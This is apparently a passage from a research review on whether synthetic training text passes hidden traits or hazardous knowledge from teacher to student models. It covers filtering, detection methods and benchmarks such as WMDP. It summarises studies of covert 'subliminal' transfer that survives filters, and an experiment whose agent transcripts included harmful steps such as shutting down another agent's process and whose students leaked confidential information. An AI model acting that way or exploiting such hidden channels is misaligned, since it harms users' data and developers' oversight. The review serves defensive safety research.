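The student picked up a skill more easily when it already had a weak form of it. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, and a student trained on the teacher's written answers to unrelated requests improved from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student, trained on the original model's answers, scored 26.6%. A student from a different model family gained nothing, although it could learn to count letters when the researchers taught it directly. If developers fine-tune a model that already has some hazardous knowledge, synthetic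 text from a more knowledgeable related model might strengthen that knowledge, whereas a model trained from scratch has none to strengthen.

The failure with written text may also be partly due to too little data. In another of their tests, the trait was a conditional rule, to answer in French if the request mentions a woman's name. Students trained on probabilities followed it 23.5% of the time. A student trained on written number lists reached 17.0% at best, and needed 50 times as much data. A pretraining corpus is far larger than any of these datasets, so the score of 0.00 doesn't prove that written text never carries such a rule.

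### Memorised pictures

Experiments with images provide some evidence that traces of individual memorised items can pass to a student. Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, studied a form of distillation meant for cases where the teacher's training images are private. A generator produces artificial images that suit the teacher, and the student trains on those images and the teacher's probabilities for them, without ever seeing a private image.

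The canaries were 500 photographs with deliberately wrong labels. Across 32 runs, each canary was in the private training data half the time. The researchers examined only the finished student and tried to tell which canaries its teacher had trained on. At a threshold that wrongly picked out only 0.1% of the canaries that weren't in the data, they correctly picked out 43.38% of those that were, compared with 100% for a model trained directly on the private images.

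This can happen even when the artificial images don't look like the canaries. In one example, an artificial image scored only 0.17 on a standard measure of visual similarity to a canary, where identical images score 1. Yet the network's outputs for the two images had a correlation of almost 0.999. Because the network responded to them so similarly, training on one affected its response to the other.

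The result is a reason not to judge training data by its appearance, but it is weaker evidence about synthetic text than it may seem. The students trained on the teacher's output probabilities, which carry much more information than written text. The generator had also been fitted to the teacher, so its images were more likely than ordinary ones to elicit what the teacher had memorized. Finally, the researchers already had every canary and its wrong label. They detected that the teacher had trained on the canaries, as Meeus and colleagues did with text, but didn't recover any image they hadn't already seen.

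Zhao and Zhang also trained students on plain labels without teacher probabilities. When an image generator reworked the private photographs and kept their labels, which resembles rephrasing, the detection rate was 12.65%. When it worked from text descriptions instead, which resembles free generation, detection was close to guessing. The leakage in the first case was probably the visible kind, since the wrong labels were still in the student's training data.

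### Random labels and memorised passages

*Dataset distillation for memorized data* comes closer to testing whether the content itself can pass from teacher to student. The researchers gave each point in a set on a plane one of three labels at random, so the teacher had to memorise them. A student given the teacher's probabilities for 60% of the points labelled about 50% of the remaining points correctly, compared with about 30% for a student given only the plain labels. In some other settings, students recovered every label they had never seen.

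Perfect recovery in those random-label tests required enough probabilities to reproduce the teacher's behaviour on every possible input, which is feasible for a small network but would be much harder for a model with billions of parameters. The leakage also depended on the temperature. When the researchers lowered it in a modular addition test until the probabilities were almost plain answers, the student's performance no longer depended on what the teacher had memorised. This fits the finding that written text did not pass on the arbitrary rule.

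Studies of language models have mostly measured whether a student can reproduce passages that its teacher memorised. In Borkar and colleagues' test, students trained on the teacher's written text reproduced slightly more of these passages than students trained on its probabilities. However, the memorised words could appear openly in the training data, so probabilities may still carry more hidden information.

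A smaller experiment in the same study is more relevant to hidden transfer. The student trained on probabilities had memorised 706 passages, and the teacher could also recite nearly all of them. Borkar and colleagues deleted those 706 from the training data and trained a new student on the same teacher's probabilities for everything else. The new student memorised four passages, none of which the first student had memorised. The researchers appear to have tested it on the deleted passages too. If so, it learned to recite none of them from the teacher's probabilities on other text. However, reciting 50 tokens exactly is a demanding test, and a student could learn the fact in a passage without being able to recite it.

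In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) trained students on a teacher's translations. The students exactly reproduced 3.4% more of the original training translations than models of the same size trained on the originals, and 57% more by another measure of memorisation. Borkar and colleagues, by contrast, found less memorisation in distilled students, but the task and the measures differ, so both findings may be right. Like most of Borkar and colleagues' results, this one concerns text that can openly contain what the teacher memorised.

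### How many bits a procedure takes

A rough calculation, which doesn't come from any of these studies, indicates how much more information a hidden signal would have to carry to transmit a procedure.

Picking one item from $N$ equally likely ones takes $\log_2 N$ bits of information. A favourite animal out of 50 therefore takes $\log_2 50 \approx 5.6$ bits. Now take a cake recipe with 12 ingredients, each from a list of 200, and an amount for each from 20 possibilities. It has ten steps, which could come in any order, and each lasts one of 20 possible times:

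$$12\log_2 200 + 12\log_2 20 + 10\log_2 20 + \log_2 10! \approx 92 + 52 + 43 + 22 = 209 \text{ bits}$$

That is about 37 times as much as the animal. Errors also add up. If each of the 34 ingredients, amounts and times had an independent 90% chance of coming through correctly, all of them would be right only about 3% of the time. Hidden signals in text have often failed to transmit a single animal or, in *Subliminal Steering*, a short statement, so transmitting a whole procedure looks much less plausible.

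Li and colleagues found supporting evidence when they let a student learn a preference through only some of the model's internal dimensions. Using 500 dimensions was enough to bring the student's preference rate close to the teacher's. They conclude that the signal takes up far fewer dimensions than the model has. A preference is apparently simple to transmit, so success with preferences is a poor guide to whether anything complicated can be transmitted.

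None of this rules out covert transfer of a procedure. Ten thousand lists of ten three-digit numbers could hold about a million bits, which is plenty of room for one. The signal is limited instead by how strongly the teacher's knowledge affects its choice of numbers, and by how much of that effect a student can pick up. Nobody has measured either for factual knowledge.

The estimate also holds only if the student has learned nothing about cakes. A student that has learned ordinary baking could guess most of the recipe and might lack only one temperature. Sending that temperature as a whole number between 0 and 2,000 takes 11 bits, only about twice as many as sending the animal. This is another reason to prefer a broad exclusion, since a hidden signal would have to carry far more information to a student that lacks the surrounding science.

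Finally, the estimate is least reassuring when the student trains on probabilities. The arbitrary rule that Dubiński and colleagues used came from a network with 420 parameters, and the student learned part of it. They also fitted a single steering vector to the task. The vector matched the student on ordinary test inputs, but when they shifted every input by half a unit, its $R^2$ fell to 0.11, while the student's fell only to 0.29. The student had evidently learned more than a single steering vector could capture.

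### Paraphrases that keep the meaning

Hidden signals can carry dispositions, whether or not they can carry facts, and developers want to block these too. One idea is to control the meaning of the text so tightly that the teacher model's dispositions can't affect what it writes. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested this in *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* with ordinary English sentences, which resemble a synthetic corpus much more than lists of numbers do.

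The researchers asked a teacher model with a strong preference for a particular animal to faithfully paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. Another model scored how well each paraphrase preserved the meaning on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 and contained no telltale keywords. They then trained a student, a copy of the same small OpenAI model, on 10,000 of the paraphrases. In a second version, the sentences were hostile to the animal, so a teacher that favored dolphins paraphrased claims that dolphins are bullies.

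The table shows how many percentage points more often the student named the animal than a control student trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases.

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Hostile sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (could be chance) | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | Not tested |

The preference transferred strongly for two animals and barely, if at all, for the other three. Contradicting the preference in the text made almost no difference for the first two.

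The paraphrases may not have been quite faithful. A second model rechecked the dolphin and eagle paraphrases and rejected about 2% of those the first had accepted. The researchers also looked for words that the dolphin-loving teacher used more often. "Wave" appeared five times in its paraphrases and once in the neutral teacher's, always in a suitable context. No person checked the whole set for fidelity, so some difference in meaning may remain, though it would have to be faint.

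So even a perfect rewrite doesn't protect a builder who rephrases web pages from the teacher's dispositions, at least when the teacher and student are the same model. The experiment doesn't test whether having a second, trustworthy model rewrite everything the first one wrote would work as a defence. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) reports that Draganov and colleagues (2026) found a teacher's sentiments could pass between model families and survive paraphrasing of the whole dataset.

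### Transcripts with the harmful actions removed

Dixit's own study concerns training data for agents, models that carry out tasks by running programs and using other tools. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 transcripts of an agent at work, in which some steps were harmful, such as shutting down another agent's process. Dixit then had Gemini remove the harmful steps and fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on each version. For comparison, Gemini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also wrote transcripts that were harmless from the start.

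The test was a fictional office scenario in which the model could leak confidential information. Nothing of the kind was in the training tasks.

| Training data | Share of runs with a leak |
| --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| Public dataset of tool use | 7.3% |
| Harmless transcripts by Claude | 11.0% |
| Harmless transcripts by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Gemini's transcripts with harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
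| Gemini's transcripts with harmful steps | 24.9% |

Deleting the harmful actions made no measurable difference, but writing harmless transcripts from the start did, so whatever caused the extra leaking was in the steps that the filter left in. The difference between the Claude and Gemini transcripts also suggests that the choice of teacher matters, although the margins of error nearly overlap.

The cause may have been visible in the data. A transcript with steps cut out may have an odd structure, or the remaining steps may show subtler bad judgement. Dixit ruled out the tool names but couldn't tell whether the wording or the order of the steps carried the disposition. The result also rests on a single scenario run many times, and all the models scored zero on other tests, which measured scheming against the model's developers. Even so, this is a fairly realistic case in which a filter removed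 everything it was meant to remove and the student was no safer.

These transcripts tested a disposition, though, and filtering probably works better on precise knowledge.

### Recovering the teacher's prompt

If filtering can't remove a hidden trait, a developer may still be able to detect it before training a student. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, start from the fact that a system prompt usually gives the teacher its trait in these experiments. They look for the prompt that would best explain the dataset. Let $x$ be a request, $y$ the teacher's answer and $p_0$ the original model's probabilities. They search for the prompt $s$ that minimises

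$$\text{average of } -\log p_0(y \mid x, s)$$

With unlimited data, no prompt can score better than the one the teacher had. Any other prompt's loss equals the loss of the teacher's prompt plus a penalty for the mismatch between the probabilities under the two prompts.

Nobody can try every possible prompt, so the SALVE method first adjusts a string of numbers that takes the place of the prompt, which is much easier than searching through words. It then has the model put those numbers into words, building up the description one sentence at a time and keeping the sentences that best predict the data.

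On number lists from teachers with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. An earlier, similar method did so in 7 runs, and seven other methods never did. SALVE also found the trait in some datasets that had not passed it on to a student. This is useful for a cautious developer, because the same data might pass on the trait if the student were trained differently. When the researchers mixed in unrelated data, SALVE still identified the trait whenever the mixture changed a student's behaviour.

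The main test used only datasets from teachers with a trait, so it gives a 90% success rate but no false-alarm rate. To measure false alarms, a developer would need to run SALVE on many datasets from neutral teachers and count how often it reports a trait that isn't there. Without that figure, a worrying description of a dataset justifies investigating it but little more.

SALVE is also a poor fit for hazardous knowledge. Corpus builders usually write the teacher's prompt themselves, so they don't need to recover it. They don't know what the teacher learned in training, and a few sentences of prompt can't describe that. SALVE was less reliable when the researchers gave the teacher its trait by changing its internal activity instead of its prompt.

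### Finding a trait that nobody has named

*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes STIFLE, a method that uses changes in the student's weights. The same teacher generates several datasets for different tasks, and the developer fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on each. The copies learn different skills, but a trait of the teacher should change the weights of every copy in much the same way.

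Let $\Delta_j$ be the change in the weights after training on dataset $j$, $\bar{\Delta}$ the average change, and $S$ a matrix that records how much the changes vary around that average. The estimated direction of the trait is

$$\hat{u} = \frac{S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar{\Delta} \rVert}$$

In effect, this divides the average change in each direction by its variance. Suppose four datasets change the trait by 0.9, 1.1, 1.1 and 0.9 and a skill by 2, 2, 8 and 8. The average change is 1 for the trait and 5 for the skill, so the average alone would point mostly at the skill. The variances are 0.01 for the trait and 9 for the skill. Dividing gives 100 for the trait and about 0.6 for the skill, so the result points almost entirely at the trait.

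Egan and colleagues tried this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with ten tasks, including lists of colours, maths problems and summaries of news stories. They estimated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from the weights learned on the tenth. The animal preference disappeared, with little or no loss of skill at the task. Pushing the model a long way along the same direction made it mention the animal when asked about something else, which a developer could notice without knowing what to look for.

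The published results are curves for each animal and task, and don't give a success rate or a false-alarm rate. STIFLE returns a direction even when the teacher has no trait, so Egan and colleagues call it a screening procedure, and someone still has to interpret the direction. They tested it only on animal preferences in one model, with the same prompt for every dataset.

STIFLE would probably miss a hazardous fact. The teacher would use its knowledge of chemistry far more when writing chemistry text than when summarizing news, so the formula would treat that knowledge as a skill and suppress it. That is reasonable for a method designed to find dispositions, but a clean result would provide almost no evidence about whether the data carries hazardous knowledge.

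Other researchers have examined the student without examining the training data. Hadley and Gultepe describe work in which comparing a student's internal activity before and after training could reveal the implanted behaviour. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports identifying traits directly from the change in the student's weights. These methods are promising for fine-tuning, where there is an original model to compare with. A student trained from scratch has no useful earlier version for comparison, because it could not write a sentence before training.

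### Checks a builder can make now

The most useful step is to examine the teacher model. A disposition may be hidden in the text it generates, but will often be apparent in its answers to questions. Hazardous knowledge is also much easier to test for directly than to find in billions of generated tokens. For this reason, Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the teacher for undesirable traits. Developers should use the same system prompt and settings for the test as they will use to generate the corpus, because a prompt alone can create a trait.

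Developers should also record the exact teacher version, prompt, seed and date for each document. They should record the teacher's base model too, because traits pass most readily between models descended from the same one. If a teacher later turns out to have a problem, they can then remove everything it wrote. The records won't show how the text had its effect, though. Hadley and Gultepe point out that even someone who traces a behaviour to the right data may see no connection between the two.

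Using several teachers from different families should weaken any hidden signal that depends on one model's weights. It does little about hazardous knowledge that all the teachers share, and each extra teacher needs its own examination. Training the student on the teacher's written text instead of its probabilities takes less work. In the experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, this kept the student from learning the arbitrary rule. A filter still has to catch hazardous knowledge that appears openly in the text.

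To find out what a teacher has contributed, a developer can train a control student. The design matches the proposed experiment with invented facts, except that the questions are about the real excluded subject and the control student's teacher should ideally have trained on filtered data. If the two students still differ after the developer has filtered both corpora as strictly as possible, the cause is either knowledge the filter can't recognise or a hidden signal.

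The comparison needs enough questions and enough students. On 400 questions with four options each, two students that are both guessing will differ by more than 6 percentage points about one time in twenty. Results also vary between training runs. In the French test, the three students trained on probabilities went through the same procedure but followed the rule between 15.0% and 38.8% of the time. Control students also have to train for long enough, because a new model seems to become receptive to hidden signals only after thousands of steps.

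## Testing what the student knows

Hazardous knowledge may still reach the student by a route the developers overlooked, so they have to test the finished model. A sensible plan has four tests, starting with the easiest to run.

1. Give the student a proxy benchmark, a multiple-choice test of less dangerous knowledge that stands in for hazardous knowledge.
2. Ask it open-ended questions on the same subjects, with no options to choose from.
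3. Run a relearning test by fine-tuning the student on the excluded subject.
4. Put reference material that contains the answers in the prompt, and see whether the student can use it.

A low score on the benchmark is, by itself, weak evidence that the student lacks the knowledge. In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) told a 7-billion-parameter chat model that it knew nothing about biology and should answer biology questions wrongly. Its score on a biology benchmark fell from 60.3% to 24.0%, about the score expected from guessing, though its parameters were unchanged.

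### Three students for comparison

Developers also need something to compare the scores with. Ideally they would train three more students of the same size, for the same number of tokens:

- a student trained on the source documents before any filtering
- a student trained on the filtered source documents
- a student trained on synthetic text that a different teacher wrote from the filtered documents, using the same prompts.

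Each comparison isolates different leakage routes.

| Comparison | What a difference points to |
| --- | --- |
| Unfiltered documents and filtered documents | Facts that unfiltered seeds could have carried over |
| Filtered documents and pure guessing | Facts stated in text the filter missed, or inferred from scattered hints |
| Synthetic text and filtered documents | Facts the teacher supplied from memory, or a statistical trace of the teacher |
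| Synthetic text from the two teachers | Memory or traces peculiar to one teacher |

The student trained on unfiltered text also shows whether the test works. If that student does no better than guessing, a low score for the student trained on synthetic data is not evidence that it lacks the hazardous knowledge.

Comparing the two teachers works only if the second lacks the hazardous knowledge being tested. If both have it, their students may learn the same amount, and the comparison will show no difference. When the students differ, developers can check whether the corpus states the facts that only one student learned.

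These tests take a lot of compute. Based on the SYNTH team's compute use for a 600-million-parameter student, a second corpus and three more students would take about 8,600 GPU-hours. If the seed collection is small, a student can't train on it for long without repeating the same pages many times. Developers would then have to use a larger filtered web corpus, which makes the comparison less exact.

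### What WMDP asks

The usual proxy benchmark is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 four-option questions, of which 1,520 are about biology, 2,225 about cybersecurity and 412 about chemistry. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly smaller version, with 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions.

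Experts wrote the questions after working out how a model might help an attacker. They asked about topics close to the most dangerous knowledge, such as research needed first, and avoided that knowledge. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed any that seemed sensitive. Of the 412 chemistry questions, 130 test general knowledge of the materials and their properties, and most of the others follow the stages of an attack. A student that had learned only ordinary chemistry could probably answer some of the general questions, so a score above chance doesn't prove that anything hazardous leaked.

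Li and colleagues also checked whether the public questions are a good proxy. They had held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Two models answered about the same share of these correctly as of the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This supports using the biology set, but two models are a small sample, and the check didn't cover chemistry.

A student model that scores low on a test of hazardous knowledge probably doesn't know enough to help an attacker. A high score doesn't show that the model could help, because it may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working series of steps.

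WMDP has been public since 2024, so a newer teacher may have trained on its questions and could reproduce them in the synthetic corpus. The student would then score well because it had seen them. Developers should search the corpus for the questions before relying on the score. Li and colleagues suggest writing new questions from papers published after a model's training data ends. With a synthetic corpus, those papers also have to be newer than the teacher's training data.

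### Right answers without the knowledge

A student can do well on multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest answer is correct in 42% of the WMDP biology questions. A student that always chose it would score well above the 25% usually taken as a sign of ignorance. Options such as "All of the above" are also correct most of the time.

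The same study tested a small Gemma model with the four options in all 24 possible orders. The model got 172 questions right in every order. When shown only the options, without the question, it still got 39 of those 172 right in every order, and 72 right in at least 20 of the 24. Getting a question right in every order therefore doesn't prove that the model knows the answer, because shuffling the options can reveal a preference for the letter A but not a preference for long answers.

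Some correct answers chosen from the options alone do require knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives an example with the options foam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut, or it might work out that the missing question is about recycling, which requires knowing something about the subject. To distinguish the two, BenchMarker has a model answer from the options alone and then guess the question. It counts the answer as a shortcut only if the model chose correctly but guessed the wrong question. The distinction matters for hazardous subjects because a student that can reconstruct the question from its options knows something about the subject.

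Comparing students removes some of the inflation, since they can all use the same shortcuts, but some may use them better than others. A student trained on a corpus full of exam questions has probably learned more about how such questions work than one trained on web pages. Developers can allow for this by testing each student on the answer options alone, then measuring how much its score rises when they add the question.

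### How small a leak the benchmark can miss

Suppose a student guesses on all $n$ questions. Its expected score is 25%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{n}}$$

A model that guesses at random on 408 four-choice chemistry questions has an expected score of 25%, with a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points. Its score will therefore fall between about 21% and 29% in 95% of cases. The range is practically the same with 412 questions.

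Now suppose the student knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest. Its expected score is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.25 + 0.75k$$

The student would have to know the answers to about 23 questions (5.6%) for its expected score to reach the top of the guessing range, and about half of such students would still score inside the range. A student that knew ten answers would average 26.8%, and nobody could tell it from a guesser by its score.

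Adding questions makes the test more sensitive, but only slowly. For a 1% leak to put the student's score at the upper edge of the range expected from guessing, the test would need about 12,800 questions, three times as many as WMDP contains.

They can do better by looking for clusters. Ten facts about one procedure are more worrying than ten unconnected ones, and they are also easier to detect. Suppose developers divide the chemistry questions by topic into groups of about 20 before the test. A guesser gets 12 or more right in a given group less than once in a thousand tries, and has about a 2% chance of doing so in any of the 20 groups. A student that knows ten answers in one group will reach 12 there about three times in four. The overall average would almost certainly have missed the same leak. (Shortcuts can also raise the score in a group, so the student trained on filtered documents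 should take the same test.)

### Scores for models trained mostly on synthetic text

Most of the published scores for models trained largely on synthetic data come from the Phi series. The table gives percentages from Liu and colleagues, who tested 78 general models on WMDP. Most of the other models learned mainly from human-written text.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
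| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 | 52.8 | 32.8 | 32.8 |
| StableLM 2 Zephyr | 1.6 | 50.4 | 33.8 | 32.8 |
| Qwen1.5 Chat | 1.8 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 | 60.3 | 42.4 | 37.6 |
| Phi-3-mini (4k version) | 3.8 | 67.8 | 50.5 | 45.2 |
| Qwen1.5 Chat | 4 | 59.1 | 43.1 | 37.9 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 7 | 55.0 | 39.0 | 35.1 |
| Phi-3-medium (4k version) | 14 | 76.7 | 53.7 | 50.9 |
| Qwen1.5 Chat | 14 | 68.7 | 47.3 | 46.7 |

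Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also tested Phi-1.5 in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* and got nearly the same results, 53.3% in biology and 33.4% in cybersecurity. They didn't report a chemistry score.

Phi-1.5 is the most informative of these models because its corpus contained almost no human-written text except code. It still did at least as well in biology as the other models of about its size, and nearly as well as a Llama model with five times as many parameters. Its lead over StableLM could be chance, but its lead over the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model is too large for that. In chemistry it matched its peers and scored slightly above the guessing range. These results are good evidence that replacing web text with synthetic text doesn't by itself lower a model's score on a hazard benchmark, though Microsoft wasn't trying to keep biology out.

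Web pages in the training data can't explain the Phi-1.5 result, but samples of web text in the teacher's prompts might have added some biology to the corpus, and the teacher could have supplied more from memory. Textbook-style training may also have made Phi-1.5 good at exam questions, including those it could answer by choosing the longest option. The score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

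Web text plausibly explains part of the later models' scores. Microsoft put filtered web pages back into the training data after Phi-1.5, and the scores rose. But the models also became larger and trained on more text of every kind, so the contribution of the web pages is unknown.

Microsoft has trained models that could help settle this, including a relative of Phi-1.5 trained only on filtered web text and the 13-billion-parameter model trained only on synthetic text. Nobody seems to have published a WMDP score for either of these, for SYNTH's students, or for a model trained only on Cosmopedia. The published Phi-1.5 scores also come from the ordinary version of the test, which shows the answer options. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) excluded Phi-1.5 from its WMDP tests because the model has no chat version. That isn't a serious obstacle, because the usual way of scoring WMDP only compares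 the probabilities a model gives to the letters A to D.

Liu and colleagues also tested a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. It scored 27.7% in chemistry, which is within the guessing range, even though nobody had tried to limit its knowledge of chemistry. A student of that size will probably get a reassuringly low score on the chemistry set whatever its training data contained.

### Questions without options

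Removing the answer options makes lucky guesses rare. Suppose a student with no knowledge of the subject gets one in 200 open-ended questions right by luck. On 408 questions, it would average about two correct answers and reach ten less than once in 10,000 tries. The ten leaked facts that didn't show up in the multiple-choice average would be detectable here.

This depends on careful grading. If a human or model grader accepts 2% of wrong answers, a completely ignorant student will get credit for about eight. The graders should therefore mark answers from all the comparison students together, without knowing which student wrote which, and count refusals separately.

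Some multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options, such as "Which of these four statements is false?" *Deep Ignorance* used OpenAI's o3 model to separate the WMDP biology questions that could stand alone from those that couldn't. Developers who keep only the standalone questions will have a smaller test, but each correct answer will be better evidence of what the student knows.

Open-ended tests can also ask the student to use what it knows. Krishna and colleagues report that two Amazon models, Nova 1.0 Pro and Nova 2.0 Lite, both scored about 82% on the biology part of WMDP. On ProtocolQA, in which a model has to correct an error planted in a laboratory procedure, they scored 34% and 49%, and on a test of longer written answers about laboratory protocols, 11% and 24%. Nova 2.0 Lite was much better at working with procedures, even though the two models' WMDP biology scores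 were about the same.

Tests that involve long procedures suit large students best. A student with a billion parameters may fail them because it can't follow a long procedure, whatever facts it has learned. In that case the student trained on unfiltered text would fail too.

### The relearning test

In a relearning test, developers fine-tune all the students on the same text about the excluded subject and track how quickly their scores rise. If the synthetic student improves as slowly as the one trained on filtered documents, it is probably learning the subject from scratch. If it improves much faster, it may already have had some of the knowledge.

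A fast rise could also mean that the student learns quickly. To check this, developers can divide the facts they want to test into two unrelated halves, fine-tune the students on text about one half and ask about the other. The fine-tuning text doesn't contain the answers, so a student that starts giving them must have already had the knowledge, worked out the answers or become better at taking the test. The student trained on filtered documents shows how much of the improvement comes from the last two causes.

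Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning can reveal knowledge that gentler tests miss. After unlearning, they trained a simple classifier to read the right answers from their models' internal activity, and it did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for a prompt that would bring back the knowledge ran for more than seven hours without success. But when they applied the same unlearning to a closely related model and then fine-tuned it on cybersecurity text, its score recovered.

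Scores can also rise because a model relearns how to guess. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 cybersecurity questions to find out why attacks had restored accuracy on some. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions on which the attack helped, and in 14% of the other seven. Some answers were also obvious from the wording, such as that a setting called "max_len" sets a maximum length. The sample is tiny, but these findings are a reason to use open-ended questions in the relearning test as well.

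### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In the model card, OpenAI says it filtered the pretraining data with filters it had built for GPT-4o. It then fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as an attacker might, once for biology and chemistry and once for cybersecurity. It tested the results with evaluations that included questions about biological risks requiring long written answers and an open-ended version of ProtocolQA.

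OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either area. High is a level in the company's framework for judging dangerous models. On most tests, at least one existing open model scored close to the fine-tuned model without such training.

This result is fairly strong evidence about the risk from gpt-oss itself, since OpenAI had better training methods than most attackers would. It is weaker evidence that the filter worked. OpenAI doesn't describe putting an unfiltered version through the same fine-tuning, so the model may have fallen short of the threshold for other reasons, such as its size. A model can also know a good deal of hazardous biology and still miss the threshold.

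The result shows even less about synthetic text. Even if Goedecke was right that much of the training data was synthetic, OpenAI doesn't say how much, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the synthetic data affected the result.

### Giving the student the answer

In the last test, developers ask the student the same questions with and without a passage that contains the answer. They learn more from the two results together than from either alone.

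| Without the passage | With the passage | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | The student lacks the fact but can use it |
| Wrong | Wrong | The student may be too weak for its other low scores to mean much |
| Right | Right | The student already knew the fact, or guessed |

The best outcome for the developer is a student that fails without the passage and succeeds with it, as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* often did. That student can answer the question, so it probably failed the earlier tests because it lacked the knowledge.

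A harder version supplies only the surrounding science, not the answer. If the student gets the question right, it has worked out the missing fact, and the developers may have excluded too little material. They can run both versions with passages about the proxy subjects to avoid putting hazardous text in a prompt.

### Benchmark scores and real harm

Knowing the answers to exam questions is different from being able to do laboratory work. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted biological tasks in a laboratory. Among those who could use language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. If the groups were about the same size, four people with language models completed the sequence and five without them did.

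GPT-4 had scored 82% on Li and colleagues' biology questions two years earlier, so the models in the trial would presumably have scored at least as well. Even so, using the models gave no visible advantage in laboratory work.

The trial had too few successes to rule out a benefit from the models. The 95% range for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, and a 6-point gain would almost double the success rate. The models also dated from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. But the result is a strong reason not to treat a WMDP score as a measure of danger. A student that scores ten points lower than its unfiltered counterpart has probably learned less about the subject, but nobody knows how much less harm it could do.

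Amazon's evaluation suggests the same thing and involved more people. Nova 2.0 Lite scored 82% in biology and 71% in chemistry on WMDP, but it stayed below Amazon's risk threshold in both subjects in an independent study with nearly 800 participants. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) appears to describe the design of the same study. People with a little scientific training wrote plans on paper, some with a model and some with only an ordinary search engine. Experts then graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. One group wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day, so the researchers could measure help with improving a plan separately from help with starting one.

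The participants only wrote plans, so the study is weaker evidence than the laboratory trial of whether anyone could carry them out. Krishna and colleagues also attribute the low risk in chemistry and biology partly to the model's safeguards, so the finding doesn't show how much the model would help someone who had removed them. The study found that the model gave meaningful help in one area, radiological weapons. WMDP has no questions about those, so even a perfect result on the benchmark would not have revealed this risk.
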